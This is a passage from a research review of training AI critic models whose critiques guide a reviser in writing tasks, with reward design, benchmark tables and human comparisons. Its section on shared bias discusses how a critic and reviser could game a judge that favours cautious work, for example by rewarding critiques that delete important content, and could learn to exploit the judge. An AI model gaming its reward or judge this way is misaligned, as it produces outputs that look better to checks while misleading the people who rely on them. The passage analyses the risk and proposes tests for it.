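- whether the critique names a real, important weakness and gives advice the reviser can act on
- whether the reviser follows the advice
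- whether the revision improves the aspect that the critique targeted
- whether the critique and revision stay faithful to the user's request

It then gives a final score from 1 to 10, which is the critic's reward. The score is meant to reward a critique only if it names a real weakness, the reviser follows it and the targeted aspect improves. But no formula enforces these conditions, so a critique that fails one of them may still receive some reward.

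A single model acts as generator and reviser, and a separate critic trains alongside it. Each training cycle has two steps:

1. The critic writes four critiques of the same draft, and the reviser produces a revision for each. If r is a critique's score, the critic learns from (r − mean of the four) / (standard deviation of the four). Scores of 8, 6, 6 and 4 become about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4, so the critic becomes more likely to write critiques like the first and less likely to write ones like the last.
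2. The updated critic comments on new drafts, and the reviser revises them. A judge that can't see the critiques compares each revision with its draft. The generator then trains on 2,000 pairs in which the judge preferred the revision, so that it learns to write the better version directly.

Kim, Khalifa and colleagues ran three training cycles, starting with Qwen3-8B in every role. They compared the result with that of training the critic once and then the generator once, on the same total number of examples. The table gives the generator's scores out of 100.

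| Critic used to train the writing model | WritingBench | Creative long-form writing | Research reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 72.3 | 39.1 | 81.9 |
| Untrained gpt-oss-120B | 75.4 | 50.9 | 82.5 |
| Rewarded for the quality of the revision | 75.6 | 45.1 | 82.4 |
| Rewarded for the quality of the critique | 75.2 | 49.8 | 82.3 |
| Rewarded for the whole process | 76.0 | 53.8 | 82.6 |
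| Same reward, with both models updated in turn | 76.7 | 54.6 | 83.2 |

Most of the gain on WritingBench came from training on revisions, regardless of which critic had guided them. The choice of reward changed the WritingBench score by less than a point, though it mattered more for creative writing. The reported margins of error cover repeated outputs from one trained model, so they don't measure how much the results would vary between training runs.

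Human readers saw larger differences. Three annotators compared texts for 50 WritingBench requests without knowing which system had written them. The majority preferred the version with alternating updates on 36 requests and the version trained in one pass on 5, and called 8 a tie.

In a separate test, the content of the critiques mattered. Before the writing model was trained, revising without a critique raised its WritingBench score by 1.0 point. A critique of a different text raised it by 0.6, and the trained critic's critique of the correct text raised it by 2.8. A critic also worked better with the reviser it was trained for. When the team used critics to train Qwen3-8B, the model gained 3.6 points with a critic tailored to it and 2.3 with one tailored to a smaller Llama model.

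### The risk of a shared bias

Joint training could teach a critic and a reviser to make the same mistakes. The critic gets a higher reward when the reviser can carry out its advice and the judge gives the result a high score, and the reviser then learns from those results. If the judge also scores cautious work higher, nothing in the process corrects this bias. On tasks with right answers, an answer key or a browser test can correct it, but only for the properties it checks.

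Suppose the reviser receives two critiques of the harbour proposal, one saying to delete the weeks after dredging and the other saying to separate the dredgers' noise from the shrimp's crackle. The first could score well on all four of the judge's questions, because it identifies a real weakness, the reviser can carry it out completely, the deletion removes the contamination, and the proposal still fits the user's request. The second could score lower, because the reviser might manage only half of it. The judge could catch the loss when it later compares the whole texts, but only if it recognises why those weeks matter.

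The bias could also carry over from one task to the next, because the generator learns to write like the revisions and starts the next training cycle with those habits. The image experiments with the sunset critic showed how quickly such a habit can become dominant unless a method like Hindsight Twins removes it from what the model learns.

In experiments that mixed partners, critics from WebLoop, ACC-Collab and the writing study all remained useful to revisers they had not trained with, so they had learned more than how to work with their training partners. But in WebLoop and the writing study, the critic and reviser being tested started from the same model, so any bias that model had would remain however the partners were swapped.

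ACC-Collab includes examples of such shared mistakes. In one, the reviser was asked what to call an organism in its earliest stages of development and wrongly chose "zygote". The trained critic agreed and supported the answer by ruling out two other wrong options. The untrained critic had also agreed, so training didn't cause the error but failed to remove it.

Kim, Khalifa and colleagues checked their judge against Claude Opus 4.8. When neither judge called a tie, the two ranked pairs of critiques and revisions the same way 77.9% of the time. This sample came from untrained models, so it can't show whether the critic later learned to exploit the judge. The human preferences are better evidence that the gains were real, but readers comparing two texts for the same request can't notice if a model has begun to write similar texts for everyone.

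None of these studies reports originality or diversity as a main result. The creative writing measure comes closest, but it scores each text separately for creative reasoning and style. To test for a shared bias, researchers could have the writing model produce 50 texts per request before training and after each cycle, then measure variety with Vendi scores and ask experts to rate originality. They would also need to train a second model on revisions made without critiques. If only the model trained with the critic lost variety or originality, the critique would be the likely cause.
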